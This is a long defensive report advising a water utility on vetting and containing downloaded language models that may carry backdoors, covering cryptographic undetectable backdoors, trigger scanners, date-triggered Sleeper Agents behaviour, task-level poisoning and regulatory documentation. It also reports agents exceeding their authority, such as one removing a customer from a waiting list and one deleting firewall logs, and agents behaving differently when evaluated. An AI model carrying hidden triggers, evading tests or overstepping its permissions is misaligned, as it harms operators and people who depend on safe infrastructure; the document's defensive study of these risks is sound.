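"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor that uses a digital signature. In a model that approves or refuses loans, for example, the attacker adds a hidden step that checks whether certain small details of an application, such as the last digits of several figures, form a valid signature. If they do, the model reverses its decision. Only someone with the private key can produce such details. To find even one input on which the altered and unaltered models disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature method is secure. Using more prompts or more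 skilled testers would therefore make no practical difference.

This proof assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. Someone who examined the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. In a second construction, which addresses that case, the attacker interferes only with the random numbers used in training, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from those of an honestly trained model, even when the tester can read all of them. The proof for this construction assumes that a mathematical problem, related to those behind some modern encryption, is as hard as cryptographers believe. It covers only certain simple learning methods, not large language models.

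The proof means that no supplier or consultant can honestly guarantee, from prompts and answers alone, that an arbitrary model has no backdoor. The utility needn't assume that a stranger has used cryptography to hide one in its model, but the proof limits what the independent testers in the UK Code can offer. It is also a reason to give them the weights, since an attacker has to hide much more from someone who can examine the model directly.

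### Scanning for triggers

TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested detection methods on a large scale. Research teams received models labelled as clean or poisoned and used them to build detectors. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models.

Testing on unseen models is the right way to judge a detector, and few buyers could arrange it themselves. But the teams had many similar models to learn from, while the utility has one model and no set of versions known to be clean or poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues point out that detectors of this type can require training thousands of models for comparison. They add that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, so triggers based on meaning would be hard to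 find with methods that try to reconstruct the trigger.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed needs no comparison models. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and collects the text it generates under 510 different settings. This text often includes poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
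2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the text.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures three effects. The model may process the candidate almost separately from the question, its output may become unusually predictable, and the answer may differ sharply from the normal one.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

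The researchers tested the scanner on 47 models containing versions of the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The researchers had poisoned 45 of them themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

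These are good results, but the samples are small. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, by the same calculation used for the prompts. The six models that wrote insecure code, the behaviour that most concerns the utility, were versions of only two original models. The last step also needs a way to score the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that changed pump numbers in a summary would need a new score.

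Triggers are often "fuzzy", which helps the scanner. Parts of the trigger set off the backdoor in all three families of models the researchers examined, and in the smallest a single token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses. However, a careful attacker can avoid this. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor rarely responded to phrases that only resembled its trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that extra training could make a trigger more exact.

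Triggers based on a theme are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers collected 512 pieces of freely generated text from the model, and only one related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a book title that would not have triggered it. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete scan, but the result suggests that the scanner's first step could recover very little.

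Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) states that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other types of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a broader defence. The announcement directs readers to the paper and an email address, so a buyer would probably need a specialist to run such a scan.

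Buyers should also wait for outsiders to test the method. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival methods on their own poisoned models, both detected fewer backdoors than the original papers had claimed, and their own method could also do worse in other researchers' tests. For now, the work gives practical support to Provision 9.2.1, because a tester with the right skills and access to the weights can scan a model for triggers, which a water company's engineers can't do. The utility should ask any firm it hires whether it scans for triggers, since a firm could carry out the penetration test that the NSA and its partners recommend without looking for one.

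### Comparing models

In *task-level poisoning*, an attacker makes a model misbehave whenever someone asks for a certain kind of task, such as summarising, without needing a secret phrase. According to *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), scanners that try to reconstruct a trigger phrase do not directly apply to such models, because there is no phrase to find.

One method compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. It first gives both models the same text and measures how much their next-token predictions differ, using 4,229 prompts from 141 kinds of task. For the three tasks with the largest differences, it then collects answers from both models and looks for words or phrases that keep appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. If at least 60% of the answers to a task contain the same new content, the method flags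 the fine-tuned model.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on 216 poisoned models based on Llama and Qwen. Each model's training data contained 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones. They report that the method worked across a range of settings with few false alarms, and that it detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones. It would miss an attack on a task that isn't on the tester's list, or content that appears in only a third of the answers.

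Of the kinds of poisoning, the utility is most likely to find task-level poisoning by itself. It can easily test summaries of maintenance reports, and the bad content would appear in many of them. An engineer would still have to recognise it, and a recommendation for a particular brand of pump might look like ordinary advice until it had appeared in dozens of summaries.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice on *ensemble methods* uses a similar comparison. An organisation trains several models on different data for the same problem and investigates any that disagree with the rest. The centre accepts that this is complex and may be impractical for lower-risk uses. The utility can't afford to train even one large model, but it could download a second from a different developer and give both the same reports. The two models would word their answers differently, so the engineers should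 compare the facts that matter, such as the pump number, the fault and any commands in a script.

During testing, this comparison would still miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because both models would behave normally until the phrase appeared. It would be more useful on live reports, where a phrase that affected one model would probably not affect the other. However, the two models could share a backdoor if their developers had collected the same poisoned pages.

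### Looking inside the model

The Australian centre hopes that explainable models will make poisoning easier to identify. Recent research gives this some support, mostly when the researchers already know what they are looking for.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger made English text continue in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a model's internal activity into patterns people can study. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Suppressing certain patterns could stop the language switch, but a pattern that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

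Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a problem closer to a buyer's. They assumed that the tester knew the hidden action but not what triggered it, and looked for the trigger in the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The utility would face a harder task, because it wouldn't know the hidden action either.

*From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using a form of reinforcement learning to train the model to describe its own trigger. This is promising for a laboratory, but it involves retraining the suspect model, which few buyers could do.

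The centre also suggests using models with a built-in way to report how they make decisions, such as reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before an answer. The utility shouldn't treat those steps as an independent check, because the same weights produce both the steps and the answer, and an attacker could include harmless-looking reasoning in the poisoned examples. At present, an ordinary security team can't run and score explainability as a test, which is a reason to hire a specialist for a high-risk system.

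### Government evaluations of named models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests well-known open-weight models and publishes findings. The findings it has highlighted concern overt weaknesses and capabilities, not hidden triggers, so they may not help a small organisation that hoped a government had already tested for hidden behaviour.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship. CAISI evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* mainly reports the gap in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also compares the model's capabilities with those of American models, and rates its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

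*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses more narrowly on how well Moonshot AI's model could carry out cyber attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the evaluators found that the model's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits. Anyone can observe this weakness by making such a request, and it has little bearing on whether a secret phrase would change the scripts the model writes for a water company.

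CAISI may have looked for triggers without reporting it. But unless it publishes a method and a result, a buyer should not treat any of these evaluations as evidence that a model has no hidden triggers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so a buyer who downloaded the official files should also check that they match the version the institutes tested.

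The public may also be getting less information than before. In August, Khanna (2026) wrote to the US Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and also raised the centre's lack of permanent leadership. This is unfortunate because a government centre is much better placed than a utility to scan the most popular open-weight models for triggers, and one published scan could help thousands of buyers.

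### A test plan for the utility

The utility should choose its prompts based on which triggers could reach the model. It has little chance of guessing a phrase planted in a report, but it can test for triggers that occur naturally. The year, used as a trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, is a good example because many systems add the date to every prompt.

The names and dates likely to trigger hidden behaviour are few enough to test in full. A utility with 60 makes of equipment could test each make with every month of the next two years, using five kinds of request. That would take 7,200 prompts, or 20 hours of server time at ten seconds each. Random sampling would miss some of these combinations.

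| Test | What the utility would do | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Published evaluation | Run the developer's questions on the compressed copy, with the same scoring | Damage from compression; a mislabelled model |
| Old reports | Compare the model's summaries of 300 reports with the engineers' own | Errors on particular equipment; phrases that keep recurring |
| Names and dates | Run all 7,200 combinations and look for answers that differ from the rest | A trigger that occurs naturally |
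| Scripts | Request 500 scripts with different dates, check them with a code scanner and read them without running them | Insecure code; unexpected commands |
| Before and after compression | Run the same script requests on the full-size model | Harm that appears only after compression |
| Trigger scan | Give the weights to a specialist | Some backdoors with a fixed phrase |

For the comparison with the full-size model, the utility could rent a larger computer for a few hours and use invented requests, so that no real reports leave its premises. All other tests should use the compressed copy with the instructions, template and settings that the engineers will use, because changing any of these can alter the output.

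The first five tests might take an engineer a week or two, most of it spent reading answers. The trigger scan needs a specialist, and if the utility can't find or afford one, it should record that nobody has scanned the model for triggers. If the tests find nothing, the utility should record what the engineers tried, but shouldn't conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour.

Language models make ordinary mistakes, so a suspicious answer doesn't prove an attack. The engineers should repeat the prompt several times, then remove one detail at a time to see which ones matter. If a single name or date reliably makes the model write a dangerous script instead of a safe one, the utility should reject the model and send the evidence to the developer. Even though it now has a trigger to test with, the utility shouldn't try to repair the model by fine-tuning, because the model could have another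 undiscovered backdoor.

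## Limiting and monitoring the model in use

The utility's compressed copy has passed every test its engineers could run, but it could still contain a backdoor. How much harm a backdoor can do depends largely on which machines the model can reach, who reads its output, and what happens to the scripts it writes, all of which the utility controls.

In NIST's taxonomy (2025), Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing applications so that attacker-controlled output does less damage. The advice is one sentence long and has no worked example. To apply it, the utility can ask what would happen if an attacker had written a given piece of output. A summary on a screen might mislead someone, but if the software turns the output into a command and runs it without supervision, the attacker would be operating the computer.

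Designing for an untrusted model also protects against hidden instructions in maintenance reports. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so it can treat a sentence in a contractor's report as an instruction.

### Isolating the server

In 2024 the NSA and its partners told organisations to run models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network, and configure firewalls with allow lists. A *container* packages a program with the files it needs and restricts its access to the rest of the computer, but it shares the core of that computer's operating system. A *virtual machine* has its own operating system, so an attacker has one more barrier to break. *Hardening* means removing whatever the model doesn't need, such as administrator rights, spare software and permission to change its own program files.

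Isolation is a second line of defence against malicious code that the file checks missed. The code might take over the container, but the container would hold no saved passwords and have no route to the pump controls. To get further, the code would also have to exploit a flaw in the isolation software.

An *allow list* names the network connections that a firewall permits, and the firewall blocks all others. The utility's list could have a single entry, which lets the program that handles maintenance reports connect to the model's server. If hidden malware on the server tried to upload reports or fetch a second program, the firewall would block the attempt and record it. That record would be among the clearest warnings the utility could get, because the server never needs to start a connection itself.

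These measures restrict software and connections, but they don't check whether the model's text is correct. A summary that omits an overheating bearing or a script with a planted weakness can still leave the server by the approved route. The script may then run on an engineer's laptop, which has its own internet connection and files worth stealing. The firewall around the model doesn't protect that laptop, so the utility also has to restrict the machines on which scripts run.

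### Granting only the permissions it needs

A model by itself can only produce text, but it can do other things when someone connects it to other software. Provision 2.6 of the UK Code requires Developers and System Operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each permission.

The model needs no permissions to summarize reports. An ordinary program can fetch one report through a read-only account, pass the text to the model, and store the summary separately. The model then cannot select which report to read or alter the original. If the engineers let the model search the whole maintenance database so that staff can ask it questions, a trigger in one report could make the model collect details from hundreds of others.

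The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, calls a related problem the *confused deputy*. Someone with few rights gets a trusted program with more rights to act on their behalf. In the agencies' example, a company gives an AI purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's name. At the utility, a contractor who can only file reports might gain similar power if the model could act on what it read.

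### Keeping useful logs

The UK Code requires System Operators to log system and user actions (12.1) and recommends that they analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour (12.2). The NSA and its partners want logs of inputs, outputs, errors and "intermediate states".

The last item is hard to apply to a language model. A typical model with eight billion weights has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Storing these numbers at two bytes each takes about 260 kilobytes per token. If the utility processed 200 reports of 1,000 tokens each day, it would store about 50 gigabytes of data daily that nobody on its staff could interpret. The UK government recommends monitoring internal states only where this could help with security. For an AI agent, the intermediate steps worth recording are the tools it used and the commands it sent, which take up far less space.

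The utility should record the full prompt, the answer, the user, the time, the settings and the hash of the model file. If someone later finds a dangerous script, the engineers can repeat the prompt, look for the trigger, and search the log for other prompts that contained it. The settings matter because most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer next time.

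A log helps only after the first bad output, and only if an attacker hasn't altered it. The NSA and its partners recommend storing logs where nobody can change existing entries, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs. The utility can have the report-handling program write the log to a different machine. The log will contain the text of the reports, so it needs as much protection as the reports.

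### Drift or compromise

In their 2025 data guidance, the NSA and its partners tell operators how to interpret changes in a model's performance. Gradual change is more likely to come from *data drift*, in which the input comes to differ from the training data. Sudden, large change is more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want a big effect quickly.

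The rule suits systems that keep learning from new data, as Microsoft's Tay did, but the utility's model doesn't learn in use. If its behaviour changes suddenly while the hash of its file stays the same, the cause must be in the input, the settings or the surrounding software.

Sudden changes can also be innocent. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would normally happen overnight. A new report form or make of pump could have a similar effect at the utility. But an attacker could also add small amounts of poisoned data over time to a regularly retrained model, and the damage would look like drift.

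A rarely triggered backdoor may cause neither kind of change. Suppose the utility's model produces 6,000 summaries a month and 2% of them contain ordinary mistakes. That would average 120 bad summaries a month, and chance would typically move the figure up or down by about 11. A backdoor that responded to one report a month would raise the average to 121. A chart of monthly accuracy would not reveal that increase, even if the extra bad summary concerned the utility's most important pump.

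The rule would work better against a backdoor triggered by the year, like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, because insecure scripts would abruptly start to appear on 1 January. But the utility would notice only if it had been measuring the scripts' security, since an insecure script can still work.

Provision 12.4 of the UK Code is a safer guide because it recommends monitoring for "sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security" without assigning a cause to either. When performance changes, the engineers should check the file's hash, the settings and the software versions, and rerun a fixed set of test prompts. If the model's answers are the same as before, the cause is probably in the new input. The engineers can then search the recent bad answers for a shared name or phrase.

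### Going back to an earlier version

The NSA and its partners want organisations to be able to return quickly to the "last known good state" if an update causes problems or an attacker compromises the system. The UK Code also recommends that System Operators ensure they can restore a known good state (5.3.1). The utility should keep the old model file together with its template, settings and supporting software.

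Rollback works well after a faulty update or when an intruder has replaced the file. It doesn't help if the backdoor was there from the beginning, because the earlier version has it too. The utility's first model also has no earlier version to return to. The utility's fallback is to work without AI, with staff reading the reports themselves and engineers writing their own scripts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), a nine-agency guide to AI in industrial control, recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need to take over, so the utility should occasionally practise working without the model.

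Restoring a file doesn't reverse what the model has already done. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treated the case as an example of unintended behaviour, so an agent can do this kind of damage even if no one has tampered with it.

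### Updating the model

A supplier can change a hosted model at any time, but a downloaded model stays the same until the utility replaces it. Before switching to a new version, the engineers can therefore finish the full evaluation that the NSA and its partners recommend. They should repeat the source, hash and file checks, compress the new weights, and run the same test prompts on both versions. If the scripts differ in ways the developer's release notes don't explain, they should keep using the old version while they investigate. The UK government requires System Operators to tell End-users before they update a model (7.4), and this notice gives staff a reason to report anything odd in the following weeks.

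Security fixes for the software that runs the model are usually more urgent than new weights, because attackers may already know about the flaws being fixed. The utility can install such a fix after a short test and complete the longer test later.

### Third-party models near control equipment

*Operational technology* means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. CISA and its partners sort the uses of AI in operational technology by level, from sensors at the bottom to business networks at the top. They place language models mostly in the business levels, where they might work on data exported from the control network. They also write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for control systems, because such models are unreliable and can invent plausible information. The possibility that a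 model contains a backdoor is a further reason to keep it out of those decisions.

Much of their advice on externally developed models concerns AI built into purchased equipment. Operators should ask the vendor how the product uses AI, where the model came from and where it runs. They should also ask for a way to turn the AI features off, and for a warning if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A water utility could easily acquire such a model without choosing it, for example in a new pump controller, so it makes sense to ask about these models as well as vetting downloaded ones.

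The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their May 2026 guidance on agents that compromised third-party components can be very difficult to detect, and that a compromised agent can misuse its legitimate access while appearing to work normally. They advise organisations to verify that components come from trusted sources, keep a register of them, and allow agents to use only approved versions of approved tools. Apart from the limits on tools, this advice adds little to the earlier supply-chain guidance.

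They also note that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a model that only writes summaries, and limiting the agent's permissions matters more.

### First case: summaries that staff read

In the safest version of the summarising tool, the maintenance reports are already on the business network. CISA and its partners recommend pushing any data from the control network out through a one-way transfer, so that the AI system has no path back in. The model's server accepts text and returns text.

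The worst realistic result is a summary that leaves out a fault. Someone who reads the original report can notice the omission, but the tool exists to save people from reading the originals. Under Provision 4.3 of the UK Code, an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk must support it with technical measures. The utility could display each summary beside its report and have an ordinary program highlight fault codes and words such as "leak" or "overheating" in the original. The program doesn't depend on the model, so a backdoor in the model can't switch it off. Urgent reports could go to a supervisor without passing through the model.

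Spot checks are unlikely to catch a single omitted fault. If staff read 10 of each day's 200 reports in full, they have a 5% chance of catching any one omission. If 20 faults were omitted, they would have a 64% chance of catching at least one. Spot checks are therefore useful against poisoning that affects many summaries, but the highlighting program is a better defence against a single omission.

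With these measures in place, the utility can reasonably use a model that has passed the file checks and the tests its engineers can run. It doesn't need to be certain about the weights, because a person still has the report and decides what to repair.

### Second case: scripts that run on control equipment

Suppose an engineer asks for a script that changes when a pump fills a storage tank. A backdoored model could write one that works as requested but also opens a remote connection or skips the high-water check for one tank. The container around the model doesn't protect against this, because the script runs on the control network with the engineer's rights. A one-way transfer out of that network doesn't help either, because someone has to carry the script in.

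The utility has one advantage here, because a script, unlike the weights, is ordinary code that a reviewer can search for a condition naming a tank or a date. A missing check is harder to notice than an added line, so the reviewer should work from a written list of the checks every script must contain. The review is much easier when scripts are short.

CISA and its partners advise testing AI systems first on equipment set aside for tests, then on realistic hardware that isn't in service, and only then in production. The same order suits a script that controls a pump. A trial run could reveal that the pump fails to respond to the high-water mark, but it would probably miss a command set to run in three months, so someone needs to read the script as well as test it.

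The equipment should also have limits that no script can change. A float switch wired directly to the pump will stop it when the tank is full, whatever the software does.

A better design would avoid new code. Engineers could write and approve a small set of scripts, and the model would only fill in values such as the pump number and the start time. An ordinary program would reject any value outside fixed limits. A backdoor could still make the model choose the wrong pump, but it couldn't add a command. This is probably the closest the utility can get to NIST's advice while still using the model.

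The utility might eventually want the model to run scripts itself, but the guidance gives little support for this. CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is involved, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of the Directorate's examples, an agent with wide permissions is asked to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". It does both, although the person asking has no authority to delete logs. An agent that controlled pumps could also carry out a harmful request from a malicious employee or a backdoor.

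If the utility builds an agent for less dangerous work, people, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval. In a notice about agents for cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggests live monitoring and a way to stop an agent. A stop button is much less useful when an agent can send a harmful command in under a second, before anyone can press it.

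### How much vetting each use needs

The May 2026 guidance states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. None of the documents provides a scale for matching vetting to privileges, but the utility could use one like this.

| What the model may do | Worst likely result of a backdoor | Vetting before use | Main limits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write summaries shown beside the reports | Staff overlook a fault | File checks; published evaluation; comparison with old reports | No outgoing connections; highlighted fault words |
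| Decide which reports staff read first | An urgent repair waits for weeks | The above, plus tests of names and dates and a comparison with a second model | Urgent reports bypass the model; spot checks |
| Draft scripts for office computers | A script leaks files | The above, plus script tests before and after compression | Code review; a restricted account; an allow list on the computer that runs the script |
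| Draft scripts for control equipment | A pump stops or a tank overflows | The above, plus a specialist's trigger scan and a well-documented developer | Approved templates; trials on spare equipment; physical cut-offs |
| Run scripts on control equipment by itself | The same, before anyone can intervene | No available test would be enough | The utility should not allow this use |

Models get more vetting when later safeguards have less time to work. It may be a day before anyone acts on a misleading summary, but a command to a pump takes effect at once.

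GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends introducing agents gradually, increasing their autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. This is sound advice for ordinary mistakes, because a model that often chooses the wrong pump will do so during the trial. But a backdoored model could behave perfectly for a year, gaining permissions every few months, until it received a report containing the trigger. Months of good summaries are therefore a poor reason to let the model write scripts for pumps. The utility should treat each new permission like a new version of the model and complete the extra vetting before granting it.

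## Recording the decision and proving the checks

The utility has compressed the original weights, tested the copy and restricted what the model can reach. Someone now has to decide whether to use the model. None of the tests can rule out a backdoor, so whoever approves it accepts some risk. The guidance gives little help with the decision but is fairly clear about what to record.

### Setting limits before the tests

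The guidance has no pass mark, so the utility has to choose its own. NIST (2026), in a draft outline of controls for predictive AI, expects organisations to define quality metrics and hold back any model that fails them. The engineers should write down their limits before testing, because people who have spent two weeks on a model may be tempted to excuse a disappointing result. They might require a score within three percentage points of the developer's, no missed urgent faults in the 300 old reports, and no unexplained commands in the 500 test scripts.

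Even if none of 500 scripts contained an unexplained command, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%, by the same calculation as for the random prompts. At 20 scripts a week, that would mean up to about six bad scripts a year. Whoever approves the model needs to know this as well as the result.

Under Provision 3.1.3 of the UK Code, System Operators choose their controls by weighing considerations such as cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". The utility could therefore decide that a specialist's trigger scan costs too much for a tool that only writes summaries. The UK government accepts in Provision 3.4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls.

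### Justifying a poorly documented model

Provision 7.2 allows a System Operator to use a model that is not "well-documented or secured", provided the operator can justify the choice in writing. The operator must also carry out a risk assessment, have mitigating controls (7.2.1), and share the documentation with End-users in an accessible way (7.2.2). ETSI repeats these requirements in EN 304 223 as Provisions 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1 and 5.2.3-2.2.

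Neither text defines "well-documented", so it is unclear whether a model card that describes the training data in general terms is enough. The utility doesn't know where its model's training data came from, so it should assume the provision applies. Complying takes only a few pages of writing.

The UK government gives one example of a justification, which is that no other supplier offers the component. That is rarely true of open-weight language models. The utility could make a stronger case by comparing its chosen model with two better-documented ones, and with the option of having staff read the reports themselves. If a better-documented model does almost as well, the utility should use that one.

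The NSA and its partners took a similar position in 2024, when they allowed for suppliers that fall short if the organisation understands and accepts the risk. A manager can't understand and accept the risk from a note that "the model may be poisoned". It would be more useful to write that a hidden phrase in a contractor's report could make the model draft a script that copies files from an engineer's laptop, and that the tests would probably not have found this behaviour.

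Telling End-users about the risk is useful, because an engineer who knows that nobody has scanned the model for triggers has reason to read each script carefully. But the utility shouldn't circulate its full list of test prompts, since a malicious employee could use it to work out which triggers the tests missed. A summary of the risks and safeguards, with instructions for reporting odd output, would be enough.

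### The implementation guide's four scenarios

In his guide to the Code, Sotiropoulos works through four scenarios. In one, an organisation builds a chatbot on a language model that a supplier hosts. In another, a software company adapts an open-access model to detect fraud. The other two involve a technology company that sells access to its own large model and a small organisation that develops or uses an open-access language model. For Provision 7.2, he gives each organisation a poorly documented component.

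| Scenario | Poorly documented component | Written justification | Extra controls | What users receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A supplier's hosted model | Benchmarks showing that it handles more languages well | Input checks, adversarial testing, rate limits, monitoring | A summary of risks and safeguards |
| Fraud detection | A model from a public hub, with no model card | Fewer false alarms than any alternative | Scans for serialisation attacks, robustness tests, use on low-risk cases first | A document on the choice, the reasons and the controls |
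| Language-model platform | A fine-tuning library that uses undocumented techniques | Its particular benefits, and tests against alternatives | Tests in an isolated environment, logs | A section of the user guide |
| Small open-access model | A content filter with limited documentation | Accuracy benchmarks | A second filter, tests for gaps | A note in the project's readme file |

The fraud-detection company is the only one of the four whose poorly documented component is a downloaded model, so its case is the closest to the utility's. The model's developer cannot supply more details, but the company uses the model anyway because false alarms matter so much to its customers. This is a reasonable commercial justification, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe, because an attacker who wanted people to download a backdoored model would also make sure it performed well.

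The company's controls are of mixed value against a backdoor. Starting with low-risk cases helps mainly against ordinary mistakes. Sotiropoulos also suggests contracting former members of the model's development team to help with testing. They might know about accidental weaknesses that an outsider would miss. However, one of them could have planted the backdoor, and a water utility would probably struggle to find former team members.

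For Provision 7.4, Sotiropoulos recommends giving users at least a month's notice of a model update and at least a month to try it. These periods suit new weights, but not security fixes for the software that runs the model.

### Lighter demands on small organisations

The Code has no exemption for small organisations, but Sotiropoulos suggests less formal ways for them to comply. The technology company adopts ISO 28000, an international standard for managing supply-chain security. Sotiropoulos considers such formal frameworks not applicable to small organisations, which can consult the British NCSC's advice instead. The chatbot's developers fix critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 days. The small organisation sets its own deadlines and concentrates on the most serious vulnerabilities.

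The small organisation also has less paperwork. It can justify its content filter on a wiki page and announce updates in a change log and on a mailing list, whereas the technology company has to provide a separate environment where customers can test an update.

Some tasks require nearly as much work from a small organisation, which Sotiropoulos still expects to rerun its evaluations for major releases and to produce signed bills of materials for its software and models. He suggests relying on file checksums until better tools for models emerge. The utility could start with a handwritten list of the weights, the template, the compression tool and the supporting software, with a hash for each.

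### The model registry

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of approved models and verifying and testing each new version before approving it. It doesn't specify what a registry entry should contain.

Besides the file's name, source and hash, the utility should record the template, the settings, the version of the software that runs the model, the approved uses and the date of approval. NIST's draft outline supports this wider list by including machine-learning libraries and model settings in a system's *baseline configuration*, the agreed set-up against which staff judge later changes. It warns that small changes to this configuration could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. Language models are also sensitive to such changes, as the edited template in the Mir2k case showed.

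Rejected and withdrawn models belong in the registry as well, with the reasons. Otherwise a colleague could download the same file a year later and repeat the work, or skip the checks because the model looks familiar.

The utility can also have the server check the registry before loading a model. A short program would compute the file's hash and block the model from loading if the registry had no matching approved entry. This takes well under a minute for a 4-gigabyte file. Someone who could edit both the server and the registry could bypass the check, so different members of staff should control them.

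### ETSI's conformity assessment

A customer, insurer or regulator may want an outsider to confirm that the utility did what it claims. Sotiropoulos leaves this out of his guide because standards bodies have a separate process for writing conformity assessments.

EN 304 223 cites another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. In January 2026, a month after ETSI published EN 304 223, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. In July, the responsible ETSI committee's web page, *TC SAI*, displayed four documents, and TS 104 216 was not among them. This is only weak evidence that it was still unfinished, because the page showed a selection.

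An assessor can already work from the wording of EN 304 223 and from ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the standard cites for examples of implementation. For a third-party model, the natural place to start is Provision 5.2.3-2, on poorly documented models. The assessor could reasonably ask for:

- the written justification, with the results for the alternatives
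- the risk assessment
- proof that the controls exist, such as the firewall's settings and a few completed code reviews
- a dated message that sent the documentation to staff

The utility could produce all of this in an afternoon if it had kept records as it went. Dates matter because a justification written the week before the assessment suggests that nobody weighed the risk at the time.

### NIST's control overlays

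SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and an *overlay* adapts a selection of them to a particular use. NIST plans an overview and four volumes of overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. The generative AI volume, NISTIR 8605B, will be the most relevant to the utility's language model.

Progress has been slow. NIST planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. When NIST updated the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October, the newest document there was still the January outline. NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A search for the drafts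 should therefore include both the old abbreviation, COSAiS, and the new one, COSIS.

Control SA-11(02) in the outline applies to third-party models and covers threat modelling and vulnerability analysis by the developer. NIST assumes the methods are the same whether an organisation develops its own AI or buys it. It links the control to data poisoning (.013) and supply-chain attacks (.05 and .051). Under the original control in SP 800-53, the developer must produce evidence that meets acceptance criteria set by the customer. A customer with a contract could therefore demand a threat model and a test report, but the utility can't.

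Two other controls, SR-04 (provenance) and SR-11 (component authenticity), would suit a downloaded model better. NIST proposes to include them, but the outline has only their names so far. The utility could do much of this work without the developer's help by recording where a file came from and comparing hashes.

NIST's template for each control has entries for assumptions, life-cycle phases and related attacks, but none for the evidence an assessor should accept. For the general catalogue, a companion publication, SP 800-53A, covers that evidence. It directs assessors to examine documents, interview staff and test whether controls work. At the utility, an assessor might read the registry, ask an engineer how a new model gets into it, and then try to load a model file that isn't registered.

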